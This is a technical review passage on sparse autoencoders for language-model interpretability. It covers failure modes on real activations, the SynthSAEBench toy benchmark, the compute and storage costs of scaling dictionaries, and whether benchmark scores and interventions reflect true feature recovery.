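Dilution also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, with five autoencoder designs and 64 to 256 active latents. Reconstructing the shape that represents a concept such as temperature or age took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. An analyst looking at either kind would not learn that the model represents years as a continuous curve.

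The failure therefore appeared first in toy data and later in a language model, although nobody knows the right number of active latents for Llama. The curves call for some caution, because the team produced them with sentence templates that varied one property at a time, and any smooth representation would trace a curve from such templates. Steering gives better evidence that the curves matter, because gradually moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's predictions gradually.

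If the parts of interest are curved, an analyst has to work out which latents belong to the same part. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by statistics of which ones are active together worked better, and also revealed a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text that nobody had been looking for.

### Rare features

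Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones, and concept frequencies probably do too. On Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, autoencoders reconstructed well but missed most of the rare features. This failure doesn't appear in toy data where all features are equally common. The London boroughs missing from the Claude dictionaries look like another example of it.

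Toy data often lack very rare features. In *SynthSAEBench*, the rarest feature occurs in about one activation in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in a standard training run of 200 million samples. A language model may represent many things that appear only once in a billion tokens, so good recovery on the benchmark would not show that a method can find them.

### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

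On toy data without noise, a dictionary with all the correct directions can bring the reconstruction error to zero. On real activations, the error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,L^{-0.317}$$

where $L$ is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 22% for one of about a million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation well beyond the sizes anyone tested, so it is weak evidence of a true floor.

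Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their autoencoders' errors, and suspected that activations contain a component without sparse structure. To check this, they trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise. By their fitted exponents, making the dictionary ten times larger reduces the error by about 9% on noise and by about 45% on GPT-2 activations. The error from a noisy component would therefore shrink so slowly that it could look constant.

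The leftover error is partly predictable, though. Shi and colleagues report that a linear function of the activation can predict between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared size. The error's direction is harder to predict, with scores between 0.15 and 0.72. Larger dictionaries also tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Rare features, curved features, a dense component, or faults in the autoencoder such as shrinkage could each produce this pattern.

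The reconstruction error can matter to how the model works, whatever the error consists of. In one set of experiments on Pythia-70M, researchers built circuits from latents and kept the error as an extra part. Removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

In toy data, a direction with high variance normally represents a strong or common feature, but variance is a poor guide to importance in a language model, where such a direction may have almost no effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a direction that had the highest variance at its site but hardly affected the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

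### SynthSAEBench

These experiments mostly change one assumption at a time. *SynthSAEBench*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, combines several changes in one large toy dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are present at once.

To generate an activation, the program draws a random number for each feature from a correlated Gaussian distribution and switches the feature on if its number passes a threshold. The threshold sets how common the feature is, and the frequencies follow a power law. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be on only if its parent is, and only one of a parent's four children can be on at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. The program then multiplies the direction of each feature that is on by the feature's strength, and adds the results to a constant vector.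 Every feature still has exactly one direction, and there is no noise.

The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because dictionaries for language models are probably too small as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that five patterns known from language models appear on these data:

- Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents but reconstruct poorly.
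- Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstruct best but have poor latents.
- Supervised probes detect features better than any autoencoder does.
- Allowing more active latents makes them miss fewer cases but raises more false alarms.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

Some of these matches would be likely even if the toy data were unrealistic. Almost any detector that activates more often will miss less and raise more false alarms, and probes have the advantage of labels on both toy data and language models. Matryoshka and matching pursuit rank in opposite orders on reconstruction and latent quality, which is stronger evidence of realism. But the researchers knew all five patterns before they built the benchmark, so it has only reproduced known results so far.

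The rankings also held when the correlations, frequencies and depth of the trees changed. This makes the result more robust, but it also means that agreement with language models cannot confirm that any of these settings are realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to choose the settings, because nobody knows the corresponding values for a language model.

The benchmark's clearest contribution is explaining why matching pursuit disappoints. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, other designs reconstructed worse. Matching pursuit reconstructed better, but its latents matched the true features less well, because its more powerful encoder was using accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error. Researchers could not run this experiment on a language model because the overlaps between its features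 are unknown.

### Whether failure on toy data predicts failure on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. The data satisfy the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that activations are sums of feature directions, so a design that fails on them is very unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that a design will work there, because real activations may also contain curved features, dense components and complications nobody has thought of.

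The second half of this argument is sound, but the first half holds only if the toy data are easier than real activations in every important respect, and they may be harder in how crowded their features are. The researchers measured crowding by averaging each feature's largest overlap with any other feature. The average was about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But overlap between random directions falls as a model gets wider, and they calculate that even ten trillion features would have an average largest overlap below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions. A design could therefore fail on the benchmark because of crowding that a larger model does not have.

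Real features may also be easier to separate than the benchmark's directions, which are nearly random, because training has arranged them. If a design fails on the benchmark, that is a reason to doubt it and to look for the same failure on a language model, but it doesn't prove that the design would fail there.

The researchers also conclude that the bottleneck is sparse autoencoders themselves, not the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that autoencoders would perform poorly even if the assumption were true, but they are not evidence that it is true. On a language model, the autoencoders could be inadequate and the assumption could also be false.

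### Why Matryoshka leads on one benchmark and fails on another

In Korznikov and colleagues' toy data, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of the features, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none. If toy results depend this much on the toy data, researchers need to know why.

One reason is that the benchmark's data suit Matryoshka. The trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, and the roots are the most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka autoencoders had nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the smallest dictionary had an obvious set of general features to learn, the roots. Matryoshka also led on data with deeper trees and only two children per parent, so the match in size does not fully explain its lead. Korznikov and colleagues' data had no hierarchy. With 3,200 independent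 and equally common features, a small nested dictionary has no natural subset to learn and does better by blending features.

That cannot explain why BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed too, since neither uses nesting. Crowding might. The theory of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse lists from a few measurements, gives a rough estimate of the dimensions needed when $k$ of $N$ features are present:

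$$m \approx k \ln(N/k)$$

| Toy data | $N$ | $k$ | Estimate | Actual dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2022 | 512 | 5 | 23 | 256 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 101 | 100 |

By this measure, the 2022 data had eleven times the space required, SynthSAEBench has nearly four times, and Korznikov and colleagues' data had no more than required. The estimate leaves out a constant factor, so it is better for comparing data sets than for deciding whether recovery is possible in any one of them. It also assumes that the directions are already known and that a slow search finds the strengths, whereas an autoencoder must learn the directions, and it estimates the strengths in one quick step.

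TopK's near-perfect score on the same crowded data limits this explanation. Crowding may make training more fragile, but it did not make recovery impossible.

Matryoshka's lead also depends on which methods were compared. *SynthSAEBench* did not include ordinary TopK, which did better than Matryoshka when Korznikov and colleagues tried both on the benchmark's data.

### What toy theory predicts about large models

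Toy models have had some success in predicting the behaviour of language models, as distinct from that of decomposition methods. The best example is how prediction loss falls as models get wider. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models in which nearly all features were in superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so they expected the loss caused by interference to fall in the same proportion, halving when the width doubles.

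In the toy models, the part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to width unless feature frequencies fell too steeply. According to Shi and colleagues, open language models came close to this prediction, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 where the theory gives 1. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width reduces this part of the loss to about 53% of its previous value. Token frequencies in real text were also in the range where the theory should apply.

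This supports the view that language models rely heavily on superposition, although other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. The overlap measurements treated each token as a feature and covered only the last step of the model, which turns activations into predictions. A direct test would be to change the amount of interference in a model and see whether the loss changes as predicted. Even if it did, that would not show that sparse autoencoders can recover the features.

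Shi and colleagues describe a result by Garg and others (2026) on how wide a layer must be for a single linear map to read its features, whichever $k$ of the $N$ features are present. The required width grows roughly with $k^2 \log N$, so doubling $k$ requires about four times the width, but squaring $N$ requires only about twice the width. A layer can therefore store an enormous number of features if few are present at a time, and a model's width does not usefully limit the size of its true dictionary.

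A layer can store many more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that must be able to compute any selection from a large family of simple logical functions, such as whether two given features are both present. With fixed depth and numerical precision, the number of functions can grow no faster than $m^2/\log m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions raises this limit by a factor of about 3.7, but it would square the number of features the layer could store. Because the limit applies to networks that can handle any selection from the family, it does not give a count for any particular language model. Real activations still differ from toy data in that a language model's layers must compute new features from stored ones, while toy data contain only stored features.

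## What scaling costs in compute, data and storage

A layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, so a complete dictionary might have to be enormous. In 2022 Sharkey and colleagues feared that building one for the largest models could take more compute than training the models. The compute required depends on how wide the dictionary is, how many tokens it trains on and how many layers need one.

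### The cost of one sparse autoencoder

With $D$-dimensional activations and a dictionary of $L$ latents, the encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every pair of a dimension and a latent, or about $2DL$ weights in all.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Encoding an activation therefore takes $2DL$ operations, and decoding it takes another $2DL$. Training also has to work out how to change the weights, which adds four products of the same size: the gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the bias subtracted from the input. Six products make $12DL$ operations per token, so $T$ tokens cost

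$$C \approx 12\,D\,L\,T$$

The language model must also process the text to produce the activations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters adds about $2NT$ operations for $T$ tokens. One pass produces activations for every layer.

Most of the $12DL$ operations multiply by zero, because few latents are active. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip the zeros in four of the six products. For the bias, they sum the gradients over a whole batch before multiplying. Only the encoder's forward pass still uses every weight, since it has to compute all the latents to find which are active. At best, this reduces the computation from $12DL$ to $2DL$ operations per token.

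### A worked example

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained its Gemma-2-2B autoencoders, with $D = 2{,}304$ and $L = 73{,}728$, on $T = 500$ million tokens.

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | $2DL$ | 340 million |
| Training the autoencoder | $12DLT$ | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ operations |
| Running all of Gemma (2.6 billion parameters) | $2NT$ | $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations |
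| Storing the activations at two bytes a number | $2DT$ | 2.3 terabytes |

Running the language model takes more arithmetic than training the autoencoder, even if the run stops at layer 12 of 26, where most of these autoencoders are trained. Stopping there roughly halves the language model's arithmetic.

Each training run took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At 16-bit precision, that GPU can do at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about two hours. Programs also spend time moving data and rarely get near the maximum speed. With careful engineering, Google DeepMind reached about 51% of the maximum speed on its own chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, training a dictionary for 12 hours costs about $24, which a university group can easily afford.

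### The open suites

Resource requirements rise quickly when a group trains dictionaries for every layer at several levels of sparsity. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, and it reports using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

We can check the formula against this total. Summing $12DLT$ over the published list of layers, widths and token counts, with five sparsity levels for each entry, gives about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, its training took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The estimate is about 19% of that.

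The autoencoders for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took about $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the model trained on 8 trillion tokens, its training took about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so this fairly thorough set of autoencoders needed about a tenth of the compute used to train the model.

Storage was a bigger engineering problem. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is about 1.13 million gigabytes), using four bytes per number. For one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion activations took about 100 tebibytes. The activations also had to be read back fast, because a sparse autoencoder is shallow and processes each batch quickly. A batch of 4,096 activations from this model is 59 megabytes, and eight chips could process it in 45 milliseconds, so each training run had to read about 1.3 gigabytes a second from disk. Runs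 on the same layer shared the data they read.

Saving activations makes sense when many autoencoders will use them. By the team's calculations, storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. For a single run with settings chosen in advance, it is better to generate activations as needed and discard them.

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion weights. If each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most were in the first suite, training would have taken about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations in total. The dictionaries still have at most about a million latents each. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one model's dictionaries, recommends using those with 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most purposes.

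### From one layer to a large model

The formula also gives the cost of dictionaries relative to the cost of the model. A standard transformer layer has about $12D^2$ weights: four $D \times D$ matrices for attention, and two $D \times 4D$ matrices for the MLP. Training the model on $T_m$ tokens takes six operations per weight per token, or $72D^2T_m$ per layer. If every layer gets one autoencoder, the ratio is

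$$R = \frac{12DLT}{72D^2T_m} = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{L}{D}\cdot\frac{T}{T_m}$$

The number of layers cancels out. With 32 latents per dimension, training the autoencoders takes as much compute as training the model if they train on 19% as many tokens.

The next table applies this to a model shaped like GPT-3, with 96 layers, 12,288 dimensions and one dictionary for each layer's residual stream. The first row uses the worked example's ratio of latents to dimensions and its number of tokens. The second uses the size and token count of the GPT-4 dictionary, and the third keeps that dictionary's 2,500 tokens per latent. All figures are relative to the compute for training GPT-3 and exclude the compute for running the model to produce the activations. Running the model would add about 0.06% of GPT-3's training compute in the first row, which is several times the compute for one layer's dictionary.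 It would add about 4% in the second row and 2.8 times GPT-3's training compute in the third, but in both rows the dictionaries take far more compute than running the model.

| Latents per layer | Tokens | One layer | All layers | All layers, ideal sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 393,216 | 500 million | 0.009% | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| 16 million | 40 billion | 30% | 29 times | 5 times |
| 1 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1,170 times | 112,000 times | 19,000 times |

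These multiples are too high for newer models, which train on far more text than GPT-3 did. With 15 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion, every multiple falls by a factor of 50. Training dictionaries of 16 million latents for all layers would then take 58% as much compute as training the model, or about 10% with ideal sparse kernels. Dictionaries of a billion latents would still take hundreds of times as much compute as the model.

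Memory is also a constraint. A dictionary of 16 million latents for one layer of this model has 393 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself. Gao and colleagues had to split their 16-million-latent autoencoder 512 ways. Storing 40 billion activations from each of the 96 layers at two bytes per number would take about 94 petabytes, close to the total for Gemma Scope 2.

### What extra compute buys

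Larger budgets do lower the reconstruction error, but slowly. For autoencoders on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Ten times the compute removes about 18% of the part that can shrink, and halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. If the formula held that far, an autoencoder that used as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained. That is a long extrapolation from much smaller budgets.

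The team also fitted the error of autoencoders that had trained until they stopped improving. With 32 active latents, their formula reduces to about

$$0.20 + 1.49\,L^{-0.163}$$

By this formula, increasing the number of latents from 1 million to 16 million lowers the unexplained share from 36% to 30%, and a billion latents would lower it to 25%. Allowing more active latents lowers both the error floor and the rest of the error, but makes the description of each activation longer.

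Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens. On GPT-4, the number of tokens required grew roughly as $L^{0.65}$, where $L$ is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents took about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. Larger language models increase the compute further because they need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active latents. The team did not have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence.

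Templeton and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between latents and training steps. On Claude 3 Sonnet, with the best division for each budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, which left slightly fewer training tokens per latent.

This division minimises the loss, which depends mostly on common features, so the best division for finding rare features might be quite different. Dead latents also make wide dictionaries less efficient, because a dead latent uses as much compute as a live one unless the kernels skip it. The largest Claude dictionary had about 34 million latents but only 12 million live ones, so it used nearly three times as much compute per live latent as it would have if none had died.

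### Why rare features need so much data

Suppose a feature appears once in a billion tokens. A training run of 500 million tokens would contain 0.5 examples on average, with a 61% chance of containing none. The most common run length in Gemma Scope, 8 billion tokens, would give about eight examples, and the GPT-4 run about 40. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the autoencoder would process an average of about 244,000 batches between examples. Rare subjects also tend to come up several times in the same document, so the 40 examples might come from a handful of texts.

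To appear 100,000 times, like the rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench*, such a feature would need 100 trillion tokens.

The usual treatment of dead latents makes this worse. Gao and colleagues typically count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. A perfect latent for the one-in-a-billion feature would have a 1% chance of activating in that time, so it would nearly always count as dead, and the extra loss term would push it towards reconstructing whatever the live latents missed. Gao and colleagues note that one activation in 10 million tokens is, in a sense, the minimum frequency for their latents, though the extra term is weak enough that some might activate less often.

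Results from the Claude dictionaries suggest that a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing a one-in-a-billion concept. Templeton and colleagues say that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute depends on the product $LT$, so under that assumption it grows with the square of the dictionary's size, and finding features ten times rarer would take a hundred times the compute.

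Training a dictionary on text chosen for its subject might take fewer resources. An auditor interested in biology, for example, could use biology papers, where the relevant features are more common. This may not work fully, because a concept's frequency in the language model's training data might matter instead of its frequency in the dictionary's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which mattered because the two datasets were very similar.

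### Scores that need little data

Standard test scores barely reflect this need for data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four autoencoder designs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and compared them with autoencoders trained on 500 million.

Reconstruction after 25 million activations, and often after 5 million, was close to its level after 500 million. Probing accuracy changed little, and interpretability and editing scores varied without a consistent trend. A hundredth of the data may be enough for these purposes. In the Gemma example, that would cut storage from 2.3 terabytes to 23 gigabytes and the autoencoder's training to $10^{16}$ operations.

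This is partly because the reconstruction score is lenient, since it uses the zeroed-activation baseline that Gao and colleagues consider misleading for the residual stream. Some of the autoencoders were also hardly sparse. One standard ReLU design on Gemma scored 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million, but about 1,300 to 1,400 of its latents were active on an average token, in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

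The learned directions kept changing long after the scores levelled off. Ghosh and colleagues paired each small-data dictionary with the 500-million one and used Paulo and Belrose's test to count the latents they shared, with the same cosine threshold of 0.7.

| Activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

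The Gemma results in the table show that an autoencoder can score well even when more data would change its directions. They don't show how much data would be enough, because the comparison includes only one autoencoder trained on 500 million activations, and two such autoencoders might share only half their latents.

The percentages may also overstate the agreement between the dictionaries. Two of the three pairs of latents that the team describes in detail have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same weights, in which case some of the agreement comes from the shared initialization. One of those pairs had an average cosine below 0.2, and its two latents had different descriptions.

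The team also tried choosing activations that were far apart instead of random ones. This raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. The chosen activation vectors were unusually long, by 29% on average in the smallest Gemma sample, so the method favours unusual activations but not necessarily rare features. It also saves less compute than it seems to, because the language model has to compute every activation in the pool before the method can choose among them.

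### What the rival methods cost

K-means compares every activation with every centroid. With $K$ centroids, this takes about $2KDT$ operations per pass over the data, a sixth of the operations needed to train an autoencoder with as many latents. At the size of the Gemma example, one pass takes $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. K-means usually needs many passes, and six passes over the full data take as many operations as training the autoencoder. Using a sample reduces this number. The tree of clusters built for Qwen used only a million activations. A tree also needs fewer comparisons. Assigning an activation to one of the Qwen tree's 2,048 leaves can take 64 comparisons at the top and two at each of five splits, or 74 in all.

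K-means needs more compute if its centroids have to represent combinations of features. Grouping the 2022 toy data by their two strongest features takes 130,816 clusters instead of 512 directions, so one pass of k-means would take 43 times as much compute as training the autoencoder on the same data.

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which Patrick Leask and others proposed in 2025, builds its dictionary without gradient training. It goes through actual activations and adds those that the existing entries reconstruct badly. It then describes each activation by matching pursuit, which picks one entry at a time. With $k$ picks from $L$ entries, a simple implementation takes about $2kDL$ operations per token. For $k = 32$ that is $64DL$, over five times as many as an autoencoder training step. ITDA therefore takes less compute to build only if it needs far fewer tokens. With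 1% as many, it would take about 5% as much compute, and somewhat less because the dictionary starts small. But every later use still takes $2kDL$ operations per token, compared with $2DL$ for an autoencoder's encoder, so ITDA could take more compute overall if it is used to monitor a model constantly.

The requirements of parameter decomposition are harder to estimate because only one full language model has been decomposed this way. That four-layer model, decomposed by Bushnaq and colleagues, has 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 2 9B. Storing the parts is no longer the main difficulty, since a rank-one part of a $D \times D$ matrix takes $2D$ numbers instead of $D^2$. The component that needs the most compute is the network that predicts which parts matter, which has roughly 540 million parameters. Training this network takes about eight times as much compute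 per token as training the original model, before counting the repeated runs with random and adversarial removals. At that rate, the decomposition would take as much compute as training the original model if it used an eighth as many tokens. The decomposition covers every layer at once, but nobody has shown how large the predicting network must be for a bigger model.

### Labelling and checking the parts

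Someone also has to work out what each latent means. At one minute per latent, 16 million latents would take 267,000 hours, or about 133 years of full-time work. Automated labelling is faster but uses compute. If a language model reads 2,000 tokens of examples to label each latent and another 8,000 to check the label, it reads 160 billion tokens for the whole dictionary. A labelling model with 70 billion parameters would need about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to do this. Training a dictionary of that size for one layer of the GPT-3-shaped model would take $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations with ideal sparse kernels, so labelling could take more compute than training.

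Even this budget mainly covers checking labels against text where the latent is active. To find cases that a latent misses, the labelling model must also read text where the latent is inactive. If a concept appears once in a million tokens, the model would have to read about a million tokens of random text to find one test case. Gao and colleagues found that a related check, for descriptions that are too broad, was extremely expensive to run with GPT-4, so they used simple token patterns instead.

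Many users can avoid most of this work. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary only has to be trained once, and that one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find the latents relevant to a question. A user can then label and check just those latents. This does not help an auditor who wants to show that a model lacks some feature, because any unlabelled latent might represent it.

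### Whether decomposition costs more than training

The fear that training dictionaries would take as much compute as training the model was mistaken for dictionaries the size of those in Gemma Scope. It would have been justified if dictionaries needed 400 features per dimension, as the 2022 estimate suggested. By the ratio derived earlier, training dictionaries that large takes as much compute as training the model once they train on 1.5% as many tokens. But the estimate was unreliable, and people have since found much smaller dictionaries useful.

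A complete dictionary would probably still take more compute to train than the model itself. Suppose the GPT-3-shaped model is trained on 15 trillion tokens and the autoencoders on 2,500 tokens per latent. Training dictionaries for all layers would then take as much compute as training the model at about 21 million latents per layer, or about 51 million with ideal sparse kernels. If the pattern from the Claude dictionaries holds and no latents die, dictionaries of that size would have an even chance of containing a feature that appears once in 20 to 50 million tokens, and would miss most rarer features.

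Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both suggest a mixture of experts, in which each activation uses only a small section of the dictionary. If this cut the remaining compute by a factor of 100, the break-even size would rise only tenfold, to about 500 million latents, because the data requirement grows with the dictionary. A one-in-a-billion feature would still be more likely than not to lack its own latent.

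## What evidence would count as transfer

Putting more resources into a dictionary helps only if someone can tell whether the result is right. Each test excludes a different alternative explanation for a good result, but no single test is conclusive. The table is ordered from weak to strong evidence that a method finds the parts a language model computes with.

| Test | Rival explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
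|---|---|---|
| Good reconstruction | The parts lose most of the information | The directions are wrong but still span the data |
| Readable latents | The latents respond to arbitrary mixtures of text | The pattern was already in the input |
| Agreement across seeds and sizes | The directions are accidents of initialization | Every run shares the same bias |
| A margin over random controls | Any dictionary would score as well | The model has learned the information but doesn't use it |
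| Predicted effects of interventions | The latent merely accompanies what the model uses | The edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use |
| Recovery of independently known mechanisms | The parts are a convenient substitute for the real ones | Large models differ from the test case |

The tests are ordered by how much evidence each gives about mechanism. Passing one test does not imply passing those above it, since a single latent can have predictable effects in a dictionary that reconstructs badly. Random controls serve mainly as a correction to all the other tests, because a high interpretability score means little if a frozen autoencoder scores nearly as high.

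Each test also has easy and hard versions. In testing whether latents are readable, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* counts a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. A harder version uses near misses by checking, for example, that a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" stays off when the text is about the Brooklyn Bridge.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

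An edit can change the output exactly as predicted without revealing how the model normally produces it. The same survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and others, which a two-dimensional activation can illustrate. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers.

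An experimenter now takes a text without the concept, whose activation is $(-1, 0)$, and copies in the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ from a text with the concept, whose activation is $(1, 0)$. The result is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The diagonal correlates with the concept and controls the output, even though the model never used this pathway before the edit.

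Editing the two coordinates separately would expose this problem. More generally, the survey recommends using values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with equally large edits in other directions, and measuring side effects. The opposite error can occur when a model computes something twice, because removing one copy may change nothing even though the model uses it.

Interventions on sparse autoencoders need a further precaution. Replacing an activation with its edited reconstruction combines the effect of the edit with the effect of whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. An experimenter can avoid this by adding only the change to the original activation:

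$$x' = x + W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

### Benchmark scores and true recovery

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines whether SAEBench scores measure feature recovery by adapting three of the tests to the *SynthSAEBench* data, where the features are known. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, using five designs at seven L0 levels, each with a quarter as many latents as the data has features.

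The comparison also included three degraded controls, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and a perfect oracle. Each of the oracle's latents had the direction of one of the most common features and returned that feature's exact strength.

Chanin measured true quality by how well the learned directions matched the features (the MCC score) and by whether latents were active at the right times. The second measure matters because a latent can have the right direction and still stay inactive. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features whose directions a dictionary had matched closely. The matching latent stayed inactive for two of these features in a well-trained dictionary and for as many as 17 in a degraded one.

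One of the three tests is sparse probing with a few latents. The other two work as follows:

- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that most damage a classifier for one concept, then checks that classifiers for related concepts still work.
- Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always coincide. It then removes the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

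The next table shows how closely each score's ranking of the autoencoders matches their ranking by MCC. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Score and number of latents used | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
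| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing correlated with recovery reasonably well. The row shown uses combinations of common features and features too rare for the dictionary. On rare features alone, where a good score would be suspicious, the correlation was weak or negative. However, the test stops distinguishing between autoencoders when accuracy is near its maximum. With 16 latents and single common features, nearly every autoencoder scored over 99% accuracy, while their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

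Targeted probe perturbation had no relation to MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents. The correlations at higher settings are not reassuring, because they were even stronger for features the dictionary was too small to include. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, though it otherwise looks acceptable there. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when computed with 500 latents, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

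The toy data could not be used to check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because they contain no text and have no later layers to influence. How these tests relate to recovery is therefore still unknown. Frozen baselines came closest to trained autoencoders on these kinds of test.

Noise is a separate problem. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times and calculated the smallest difference he could detect by comparing two single runs. That difference was 0.016 for interpretability but 0.075 for the part of RAVEL that measures whether an edit changes the intended attribute. He then trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

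### Board games, compiled programs and planted neurons

Toy data have known features but no computation. Several test beds add a trained or constructed network while keeping part of the answer known.

Board games are one such case. A transformer that learns to predict chess moves from transcripts must keep track of the board, and the rules determine the board's state after every move. Shi and colleagues report results by Karvonen and others (2024), who measured how well dictionaries recover that state. Their coverage metric measures how well a single latent can detect each property of the board. Their board reconstruction metric measures how well latents that were at least 95% precise on one set of games can fill in the board for new games.

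| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries, untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Supervised linear probes, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between the first two rows is far wider than the one Heap and colleagues found with interpretability scores on large Pythia models, so the dictionaries clearly capture something the transformer learned. However, they miss much of what a probe can recover. A high score can also mislead. Reconstruction still reached 0.52 in the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, because pieces often stand on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

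In this case the experimenter knows the board, but the transformer may represent it in terms that differ from the experimenter's list of properties. Compiled models avoid this uncertainty. *Tracr* (2023) converts human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, so the experimenter knows each variable and each step. Other researchers have used it to check a method for detecting circuits automatically. But these weights don't come from training, and they are probably tidier than any that do. The *Tracr* paper suggests circuits reverse-engineered from trained models as a more realistic alternative.

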